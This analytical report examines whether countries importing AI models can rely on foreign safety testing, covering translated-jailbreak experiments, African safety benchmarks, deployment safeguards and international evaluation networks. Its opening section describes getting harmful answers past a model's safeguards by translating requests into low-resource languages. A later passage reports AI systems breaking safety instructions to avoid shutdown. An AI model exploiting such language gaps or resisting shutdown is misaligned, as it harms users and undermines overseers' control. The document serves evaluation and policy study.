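Gaikwad tested whether the gap exists in a current model by machine-translating 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad gave the English originals and the translations to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and used Llama Guard, another Meta model, to label the answers safe or unsafe. The experiment took about two hours on a consumer machine.

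Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted material, because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones at all. This is reasonable, but it also removed the requests on which the model misbehaved in English. The remaining 75 gave these results:

| Language | Unsafe answers to standard requests (of 50) | Unsafe answers to requests with added context (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
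|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In languages other than English, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = 0.0013).

The calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they are answers to the same 75 requests in five translations. A request that gets past the model's safeguards in Hindi may well do so in Bengali too. Going by the table, the 35 unsafe answers could come from as few as ten distinct requests, four standard and six with context. Comparing one language at a time with English avoids this problem. Eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight being unsafe in Swahili rather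 than in English would be one in 256 (0.5⁸). For Tagalog, with five such requests, it would be one in 32. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but a few requests may account for much of the 9.3% rate.

Labelling errors are a more serious problem. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version of Llama Guard on conversations in African languages, and it scored about 38 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. No Yoruba speaker has checked the six unsafe Yoruba answers to requests with context. Gaikwad thinks the probe's figures are a lower bound because machine translation weakens the prompts, a problem Cohere For AI's primer also described. But if Llama Guard labelled safe answers as unsafe, the true rates would be lower than those in the table.

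Gaikwad also compares the 9.3% with the 79% success rate that a 2023 study reported for attacks on GPT-4 in languages with little training data, and suggests that safety training has narrowed the gap since then. The two figures aren't comparable, because the earlier researchers tested a different model with different requests and counted a request as successful if it worked in at least one of several languages. By that count, Gaikwad's rate would be between 13% and 47% (10 to 35 of the 75 requests).

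Even if all the labels were correct, the probe would be weak evidence that foreign tests omit harms. Every request came from HarmBench's English list, so the model failed on harms already on that list, and an automated procedure found the failures. These failures are a reason to test known harms in more languages, as much larger studies have done.

### What African experts added

UbuntuGuard is more relevant to harms that tests miss, because local people supplied its starting material. Google's Amplify Initiative had recruited 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. They wrote 8,091 queries on sensitive subjects. One concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks, a subject that a test designer in California would probably not have thought of.

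Abdullahi and colleagues selected some of the English queries and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for responding to each. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant followed or broke the rules, and the researchers used Google Translate to translate everything into African languages. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, checked 20 samples apiece. An automated score screened the rest, and the researchers discarded one language, Tumbuka, because its translations were poor.

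The resulting benchmark tests whether a model can act as a filter by distinguishing conversations that break the rules from those that follow them. It doesn't test what a chatbot would tell a patient. DeepSeek-3.1 did best in the ten African languages, with an F1 score of 81, down from 98 in English. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for filtering, fell from 95 to 52. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, rose slightly from 58 to 61, but its English score was low.

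Six of the seven general-purpose models scored above 96 on these African scenarios when the rules and conversations were in English, so the models could mostly apply a local rule once someone had written it down. Scores dropped when the language changed, though translation errors may explain part of the drop. These results are consistent with Gaikwad's proposal to have local people find new harms and use automation to search for more cases of them. But they don't show how many of the harms the experts identified were missing from existing benchmarks, which is the most important number for Gaikwad's argument.

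An American company organised the collection of these queries, so a country doesn't need its own testing institute to get local knowledge into a benchmark. But the pilot covered only six countries, and a government elsewhere can't assume its country will be included next. More African safety benchmarks are appearing, including *AfriGuard* (2026) and TukaBench, a collection of culturally specific jailbreaks.

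### India's unfinished institute

Rudra Chaudhuri, of the Indian policy initiative Global Innovation Square, wants India to have a permanent national institute to test AI models. In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026), he writes that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users, so officials can't find out whether a model is safe and works in Indian languages and contexts. He also argues that the armed forces shouldn't depend on a vendor's own checks, especially for systems that may inform decisions about the use of force.

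His other two reasons are about influence. Governments and companies are writing standards now, and India will have little influence on them without measurements of its own. India could also become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries. Both would be reasons to build an institute even if its tests rarely found anything foreign evaluators had missed, so they don't add to the safety case for local testing.

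India's IT ministry announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 to link it with companies and research institutions. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that at a conference on 7 October, the chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission spoke of the institute as still to be formally set up. He said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were already in place. At the same conference, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

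The delay is a practical reason not to make deployment wait for a national institute. More than twenty months have passed since the announcement, and Opus 5 was Anthropic's newest Opus model for only two months. A health ministry could start sooner by asking nurses and pharmacists to list the dangerous advice they hear and running automated tests based on it. It would still need adequate access to the vendor's model.

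### Can reports from users close the gap?

Repairs after release can't replace local testing, because developers can only fix the faults they hear about. When a user reports a bad answer, the developer can update the model for every country. Gaikwad agrees that this does real good, but points out that it depends on who can report a harm, in what language and to which institution. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. If the mother of a child poisoned by the fever remedy tells only a village clinic, the case may never reach the developer, and faster updates wouldn't help.

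Anderson's cash machine example shows how much reporting can matter even in English-speaking countries. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud, whereas British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. In June 1992 a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, that estimate rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000.

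A legal duty to report incidents is therefore not enough. India already has one, according to government sources cited in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Patients would also need a way to complain in their own language, and someone would have to pass the complaints on to the developer. A ministry could arrange this without a testing institute, and probably should, but it would learn of each harm only after someone had suffered it.

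### What would refute the argument

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the thesis. In the first, an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do. In the second, the harms that English benchmarks miss are spread at random across languages and jurisdictions. In the third, incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers deal with non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

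Gaikwad treats the laptop probe as a first test of the second result, because an even spread of unsafe answers would have counted against the thesis. But the probe measured failures only on listed harms, so it could not show where the unlisted harms are.

The health ministry could try the first test itself. It could give a group of nurses and an automated attacker the same chatbot for the same number of hours, have local doctors judge the answers, and count the dangerous ones that only the nurses or only the attacker found. If the attacker found nearly everything the nurses did, the ministry could leave most of the testing to foreign evaluators and insist only that they cover the country's languages. If the nurses found many dangers that the attacker missed, their work would be worth paying for again with the next model.

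## The case that safety depends on the deploying institution

Even if the nurses found every dangerous answer that the ministry's chatbot can give, and the developer corrected them all, patients could still be harmed. The ministry might close its telephone advice line to save money, or clinics might turn away anyone the chatbot has told not to worry. Some researchers conclude that no test of a model, foreign or local, can settle whether its use is safe.

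Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues this from an African perspective. She works for Research ICT Africa and serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from interactions between the system, the institution that deploys it and the people it affects. They include discrimination, surveillance and the inability to challenge an automated decision. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country, because its relationships with institutions and people are different there.

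Orembo's examples are credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, automated welfare with no appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. The identity and welfare systems could do harm even with faultless software, because the harm comes from the rules for using them. Translation is a weaker example. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, but a Tigrinya speaker could catch this one by testing the software alone.

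Her point about disclosure is harder to answer with more testing. She thinks safety frameworks assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press strong enough to expose failures. Where these exist, a transparency report can lead to consequences. A candid system card helps patients much less in a country where no journalist will read it and no regulator can act on it.

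Orembo also supports testing models. She sides with people who favour local or joint testing, and proposes a regional institute under the African Union to test imported systems. Others make stronger claims. *Preliminary Report* states that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a permit for high-risk systems, claims that safety work on models "will always fail". Its evidence includes discriminatory healthcare algorithms and biased hiring systems, which it blames on unregulated deployment. But a test that compared the algorithms' outputs for different groups could have found much of that bias, so these cases don't show that testing models is futile.

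### The portability trap

The theory behind this position predates today's chatbots. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap", in which people reuse a system designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead them or do harm. The paper is about fairness in machine learning, and its main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court.

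Suppose the vendor guarantees that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit if the court uses the recommended thresholds. The guarantee describes the score, but a judge decides who goes to jail. If she follows the score only some of the time, the real disparity may exceed the limit. If she departs from it more often for defendants of one race, the guarantee may be worthless. Leaving the judge out of the analysis is what Selbst and colleagues call the "framing trap". A designer can avoid it by accounting for how judges in a particular court behave, but the resulting system may not suit other courts.

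Selbst and colleagues also recount the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had considered different electrical sockets, but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

The portability trap is a problem for reweighting too. Selbst and colleagues object that the usual methods of adapting a model to a new setting treat the setting only as a change in the data. For example, correcting for the number of patients who write in language B doesn't reveal whether a nurse reads the answers. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula could in principle include the nurse as another variable, but somebody would first have to measure outcomes with and without her. The developer tested Opus 5 without nurses, so the ministry has no figure to reweight.

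Institutions also change when a new technology arrives. When two identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians extended an existing power struggle to who would run the machines and interpret the images. Such changes make an institution harder to assess, because a clinic inspected before it adopts a chatbot may work quite differently a few months later.

### A framework with four levels

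Evaluators have tried to turn these ideas into a method. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) has four levels and is meant for projects in low- and middle-income countries.

At Level 1, evaluators check whether the AI system performs as intended. They compare its responses with a "golden dataset" of ideal interactions and try to break it with hostile or unusual inputs. The recommended minimum is 30 to 50 items with expert review. That is a small sample for safety testing, since 50 conversations would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in 100.

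Level 2 measures whether people use the product and return to it. At Level 3, evaluators study whether it changes what users think and do, and track at least one early warning sign of harm. For the ministry, that might be the number of patients who put off going to hospital after using the chatbot. Level 4 compares real outcomes, such as illness, between people who had the product and people who didn't. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, because someone with a poor diet may talk to a chatbot every day and still eat badly.

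A Level 4 trial measures the chatbot and the clinics together. A good result shows that this model helped in these clinics, but not how much of the benefit came from the staff. Evaluators need a process evaluation to find that out, because it examines whether the right people do the right things in response to the tool. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for making process evaluations part of the framework. The playbook recommends them as an addition to the four levels but leaves them out of its minimum requirements, so an organisation could meet those requirements without checking whether nurses read the chatbot's answers.

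### What the institution must have in place

Supporters of this position want governments to verify safeguards in the deploying institution as well as in the model. They make five demands across several works.

The institution needs staff who can overrule the system. A nurse can see that a child is limp, while the chatbot has only the mother's description. But permission to overrule the system helps little if staff have no time to use it, and they may use it badly. According to Selbst and colleagues, some judges defer to risk scores, some ignore them, and others depart from them in biased ways. A government would therefore need to know how often staff overrule the system and whether they are right to do so.

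People affected by a decision need a way to appeal it, because they often know things the staff don't. A woman who loses her benefits may know that the income on her file belongs to somebody else with the same name. *Preliminary Report* warns that many systems are too opaque for people to get an effective remedy when a decision violates their rights. In a health service, an appeal could simply be a second opinion from a person, though patients would have to know that the first one came from a machine.

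The ministry must also keep a fallback, such as its telephone line, for when the system fails. Power and internet connections go down, and a provider may withdraw a model. Downloading the weights removes only some of this dependence. *When Openness Fails* (2025) describes hypothetical institutions that adapt an open model to a local dialect, then find that they lack the money and staff to maintain it without the developer's constant help.

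Legal liability matters because several organisations usually contribute to a single answer. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a third party's model writes a therapeutic reply, and her momentary stress ends up as a formal report. Each organisation typically sees and controls only its own part, so each can blame another. A law that names who must pay gives at least one of them a reason to examine the whole chain. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, worries that governments will overlook this, because the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train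 the models.

Finally, the institution should keep a record of harms, or nobody can tell whether the other safeguards work. It can't rely on its staff alone, since they may prefer not to record their own mistakes. British banks once denied that their cash machines made errors. Orembo notes that civil society groups often see harms long before they appear in official reporting systems, so the record should accept reports from these groups.

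### Can anyone measure this?

One objection is that safety cannot be measured if it depends on staffing, courts, the press and office politics. A developer could dismiss any bad result, or a critic any good one, by attributing it to the clinic where it occurred. Selbst and colleagues accept that some social systems are too complex to model, and recommend strongly resisting new technology in those cases. Hospitals are complex too, so this advice would rule out a great deal of new technology.

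More practically, they also suggest including at least one social element in the analysis and saying which ones it covers. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. Evaluators ask people in the institution what worries them, turn each worry into behaviour they can observe, test for it, and keep monitoring it after launch. In the paper's example, evaluators measure a school's concern about over-reliance on a chatbot by changes in how often teachers review its content. Using the same definitions at every site makes the results comparable. But Schwartz and colleagues admit that the work may be beyond many teams acting alone, and a health ministry with little money would probably be one of them.

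Some evidence suggests that testing AI in realistic use adds information. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Evaluators tested them with scripted prompts, with people trying to break them, and with people using them for ordinary tasks. NIST (2025) published example risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts but 2.80 in ordinary use. An application meant to discuss television shows without spoiling the plot scored 2.29 with scripted prompts but 4.29 in ordinary use. If ordinary use is the standard, the scripted tests overstated the risk of the meal planner and understated the risk of the television application. However, the scripts had only eight prompts for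 meals and three for television, and the testers weren't patients or nurses in a real institution.

### Hazards from outside the institution

Assessing the deploying institution does not prevent misuse by people outside it. A clinic may have excellent nurses and a generous appeals process, but a criminal abroad can still use the same model to attack its computers. Orembo calls frontier risks "legitimate concerns", and Neumann and Singh want their audits to complement tests of the model. Under this more modest version of the view, a government would accept a competent foreign institute's findings on cyberattacks and focus its own effort on assessing the clinic.

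The two kinds of risk are harder to separate when the system is an agent, because staff can overrule an agent only if it obeys them. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel's warning that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents won't violate instructions. In the laboratory, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The ministry's chatbot only writes answers, so a nurse can ignore it. If the ministry later let it order medicines, the nurse's power to stop it would depend partly on whether the model follows instructions.

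### Compared with what?

Weak institutions also do harm without AI. If patients in a remote district now get medical advice from a shopkeeper, a chatbot without an appeals process may still be an improvement. Insisting on all five safeguards would keep the chatbot out of the places with the fewest nurses. Under the playbook, evaluators likewise decide what people would use without the product, which may be a human teacher or a paper form.

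The comparison has to include everyone who would switch to the chatbot, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shopkeepers give dangerous advice 8% of the time, nurses 1% and the chatbot 5%. If all its users would otherwise have asked a shopkeeper, the chatbot prevents 3,000 pieces of dangerous advice in 100,000 consultations. If 40% of them would otherwise have asked a nurse, the rate without the chatbot would have been 5.2% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 1%), and the chatbot prevents only 200. If the ministry then cuts nursing posts because the chatbot seems to be working well, more people who would have asked a nurse will use it instead, and the benefit will shrink further.

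The scale of deployment also matters. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. Similarly, a shopkeeper's wrong advice about a medicine affects one village, but the same advice from a chatbot would reach every district at once. These are good reasons to require a record of harms and a fallback, even where the existing service has neither, but weaker reasons to refuse a chatbot that would clearly improve on what patients have now.

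### Evidence that would separate this view from local testing

Both views predict that a model that does well on safety tests in one country will sometimes do harm in another. To tell the views apart, researchers would need to vary the model and the institution separately. Suppose local testers find that model A gives 200 dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations and model B gives 600. The table shows how many of these answers would reach patients under three invented conditions.

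| | No nurse | Nurses catch 90% of errors from both models | Nurses catch 50% of A's errors and 90% of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| Model B | 600 | 60 | 60 |

With no nurse, or with equally careful checking, A is safer than B, as the local test predicted. Nurses still matter a great deal, but the ministry could choose a model from the test alone. In the last column, nurses check A less carefully because it is usually right, so the better model does more harm. If this often happened in clinics, local tests of the model would lead ministries to the wrong choice. If the model's local test score mostly predicted harm, whatever the clinic did, the case for judging institutions would be much weaker.

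*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) reports an experiment of this form, but with AI agents in place of people. The researchers ran 33,924 simulated games in which seven groups of agents, each group using a different model, played under the same five sets of rules. The set that was safest for agents using Gemini 3 Pro was the least safe for four of the other groups, so nobody could have picked the safest set in these games without knowing the model. Nurses and patients may behave very differently from simulated agents, and finding out would require field trials in clinics.

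## The case for testing jointly and recognising each other's results

Field trials in clinics, tests in local languages and attacks on a model's safeguards all need skilled people, and few importing countries have enough of them to do all three. Supporters of joint testing want governments to share methods and divide the work, so that one competent team produces each result and many governments use it. A country would still rely on foreign evaluations for most hazards, but it would contribute some of its own and have a say in how other countries test.

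Sharing the work could save a lot of testing time. As an invented example, suppose ten countries each have 400 hours for testing. All of them worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing for each risk takes 100 hours, and any one team has a 20% chance of missing a given serious fault.

| | Hours each country spends on the two hazards | Hours left for local tests | Chance that a country never learns of the fault |
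|---|---|---|---|
| Every country tests alone | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| One team tests each hazard for all | 20 | 380 | 20%, and all ten miss it together |
| Two teams test each hazard for all | 40 | 360 | 4%, and all ten miss it together |

If one team tests each hazard for every country, each country has nearly twice as much time for local work, but a mistake by that team affects them all, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX. Adding a second team takes only 20 more hours per country and cuts the risk of a shared mistake to 4%, though the risk falls less if both teams follow the same manual.

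### The Network

Some governments have begun to work this way. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, governments meeting in Seoul said that their new AI safety institutes would share good practice and test data and work towards compatible testing guidelines. That November, ten members set up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists them as the United States, Canada, the UK, France, the EU, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

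The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026, explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members have refocused on the science of evaluation. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. They did not agree on how to test a whole AI system rather than just a model, or on what evaluators should do first when money is short.

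The Network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside bodies that assess models for governments and businesses.

### What the guidance asks of evaluators

An evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. For the health ministry, the question could be "how often does the chatbot tell a parent to wait when the child needs a hospital?", because "is the chatbot safe?" would be too vague. If the question has several parts, such as recognising an emergency and explaining it clearly, each part gets its own score.

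The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks and, where possible, reads the questions. The evaluator checks whether they are hard enough to separate good models from mediocre ones, whether there are enough of them, and whether the model might have seen them in training. Keeping questions private reduces the risk of that exposure but also limits what governments can share openly.

The protocol is the full procedure for putting questions to the model and scoring its answers. The Network wants the same grading for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best that each model can do. Prompts should also resemble real use as far as is practical.

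Evaluators who adjust their prompts along the way must not report results on the questions they used for adjusting. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests keeping two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Reliably catching a one-in-100 fault takes about 300 conversations, which would all have to be in the final set, so the evaluator would need 1,000 to 1,500 in total. A ministry that tests the vendor's chatbot exactly as supplied, however, would have little to tune.

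If an LLM judge marks the answers, people should check its marks on a representative sample. In an importing country, the ministry would need a separate sample for each language, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide poor marking in one of them. Suppose people check 200 marks and agree with 186 of the 190 in English and five of the ten in language B. Overall agreement is 95.5%, but agreement in language B is only 50%, which is no better than chance.

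Evaluators should begin with small trial runs and keep full logs that include the model version, provider, settings and whether safeguards were on. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores, because providers sometimes serve a weaker version of the same model. They should also read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or suspected it was being tested, and report results with a margin of error.

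This applies only to automated tests that use existing questions, and mostly to tests of capability. The Network leaves out red-teaming, agents, studies of uplift (how much a model adds to what a person could already do) and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves out how to write new tests and how to interpret results. A ministry could therefore follow every step and still have no test question about the toxic fever remedy. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will give particular attention to agents next.

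### Methods, results and legal recognition

The first degree of cooperation is to use common methods, which exist for frontier AI within those limits. Governments can go further and share results. In 2024 the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the result with its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The Network's members have also run joint tests, including tests across languages and on cyber tasks.

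This kind of sharing requires someone to have access to the model, often through a voluntary agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements the two companies signed in August 2024 were not legally binding. Some details also have to stay secret. Canada's institute favours maximum transparency, but UK AISI notes that it would still withhold successful jailbreaks and sensitive test data on hacking and on biological, chemical or nuclear hazards. A country that receives only the conclusion of a biological weapons test has to trust the testers, much as it would under plain reliance.

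The third degree is mutual recognition with legal effect, in which each government accepts the other's finding as meeting its own legal requirement. The Network's guidance doesn't oblige members to do this, and recognition would be hard to build on that guidance alone. Two members could run identical tests and both find that a model handles 96% of harmful requests safely, yet one could approve the model and the other refuse it. Recognition requires them to agree on what counts as a pass, but interpreting results is one of the subjects the Network left out.

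A foreign result can also satisfy a legal requirement only where one exists, and of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU had one. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so an institute in Singapore at least knows what standard of evidence to aim for. Most other importing governments would have to write a requirement before they could accept any result as meeting it.

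### Pledges made in 2026

Governments and companies have made several promises that bear on joint testing. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at India's AI Impact Summit in February. The participants, who include global frontier AI companies and India-based innovators, promise to provide evidence on how AI affects jobs and productivity. A second commitment covers multilingual and contextual evaluation. Under it, organisations and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultures, with flexibility in which tools and methods they use.

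Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, read this as a clear though nonbinding requirement that developers test their models in many languages. The quoted wording is looser, since a company could help build a Swahili benchmark without running its own model on it. Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitment could become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies and regular publication of detailed results.

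In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a broader appeal. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with sufficient access to models, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The appeal is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

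Counts of the signatories vary. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried 22 names on 21 September, the number Hindustan Times gives. Two signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the 22 names represent 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, either because another had joined or because Finland was counted twice. By 13 October, the figure in Komaitis (2026), *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, was more than 30. The appeal was open to new signatures, which would explain the increase.

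The absences matter more than the number of signatories. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Only five of the Network's ten members were on the first list of signatories (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). Even governments that already test together therefore disagree about how much further to go, or at least about whether to do it this way.

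By November France had its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, backed it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The developers undertake to disclose known risks and provide ways of shutting models down. Independent assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. An importing country could read the directory without belonging to any network, which would make this the most useful of the promises if it is kept. But the French announcement includes no timetable or penalties, and the French group CeSIA complains that the call lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed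 after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Governments that do so would have to decide which approaches are equivalent to their own before they could recognise each other's results.

### Who is outside, and whose harms count

Most importing countries don't belong to the Network. Counting every EU state, it represents 35 countries and leaves out more than 150 members of the United Nations. Kenya is the only African member, and no country in Latin America or South Asia belongs. India has hosted a meeting of the Network but isn't a member. Non-members can use the published guidance for free, but they have no vote on which hazards the members test next and no right to see results that members exchange privately.

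The UN is open to all of these countries. In February 2025, governments held consultations there on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, 2025) gave the Nordic countries' position. A dialogue can give every government a hearing, but most of them also lack testers.

Common methods may also entrench the founders' idea of harm. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators choose from existing tests, so their results depend on which tests exist. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found far more evaluation tools for English than for other languages, and only one benchmark for many languages with millions of users. Translating the English tools wouldn't solve this. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated Western health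 test may omit the symptoms Indian patients will ask about. An evaluator could follow the guidance and get a reproducible score without testing the model's answers about tuberculosis.

This is a good objection to a shared list of harms, but a weaker one to shared methods. Community health workers in India helped Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project build Samiksha, a set of evaluations that draws on the workers' knowledge of how people look for health information. Rules for separating tuning questions from final ones, checking the judge and keeping logs would work just as well with these workers' questions as with a Californian researcher's. The Network could share the procedure and leave the questions to each country, though it would first need to write guidance on making new tests.

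### Access that another government controls

Members also have unequal access to models. The UK institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Yet this year the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. Washington reversed the decision in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

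Dividing the work makes this weakness worse. If the other members had left cyber testing to the UK, none of them would have had its results for Mythos 5.1, and all would have depended on the American institute to share its own. A smaller country that lost access would have less to bargain with than Britain did. The two-team arrangement helps only if the second team can get the model without the first government's permission, and no government outside the United States can guarantee that for an American company's unreleased model.

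### One overseer or many institutes

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compares the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since called for a body with a narrower role. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, that body would set standards for containing models with advanced hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents. The scientists think voluntary commitments by companies are not enough.

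Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts that it should have a single overseer. He prefers the way internet security developed. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, the United States got a coordination centre for such emergencies, but it never became a world authority. Response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected them. He wants evaluation institutes to grow in a similar way, each with expertise in how its own country uses AI, because a researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk in a language or public service that one in Silicon Valley misses. Common standards would make their results comparable, accreditation would show which institutes can handle frontier systems securely, and accredited institutes would have a route to controlled access.

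This answers the complaint about the founders' idea of harm better than a central body would, and it lets outsiders take part. The comparison with internet security is weaker on access. A response team could examine infected machines because its own university or company owned them, but an evaluation institute in Nairobi can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. Someone would still need the power to make developers give his accredited institutes access to their models.

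An international agency might eventually have that power, but probably only if the developers' home countries joined it, and neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him calling instead for the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws now and hold developers liable.

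Importing countries can't enforce European or American law, but they can set conditions as customers. Several health ministries buying similar chatbots could all demand that vendors give one shared testing team access before each upgrade and let it share the results with every ministry in the group. Each ministry could add questions in its own languages. The team would have access only to the product on offer, so it couldn't replace a national institute's tests of unreleased models. A small group of buyers also might not bring enough business to make vendors agree. But the ministries could ask for these terms in their next contracts, without waiting for a treaty or an invitation to join the Network.

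## Do safeguards hold in other languages and cultures?

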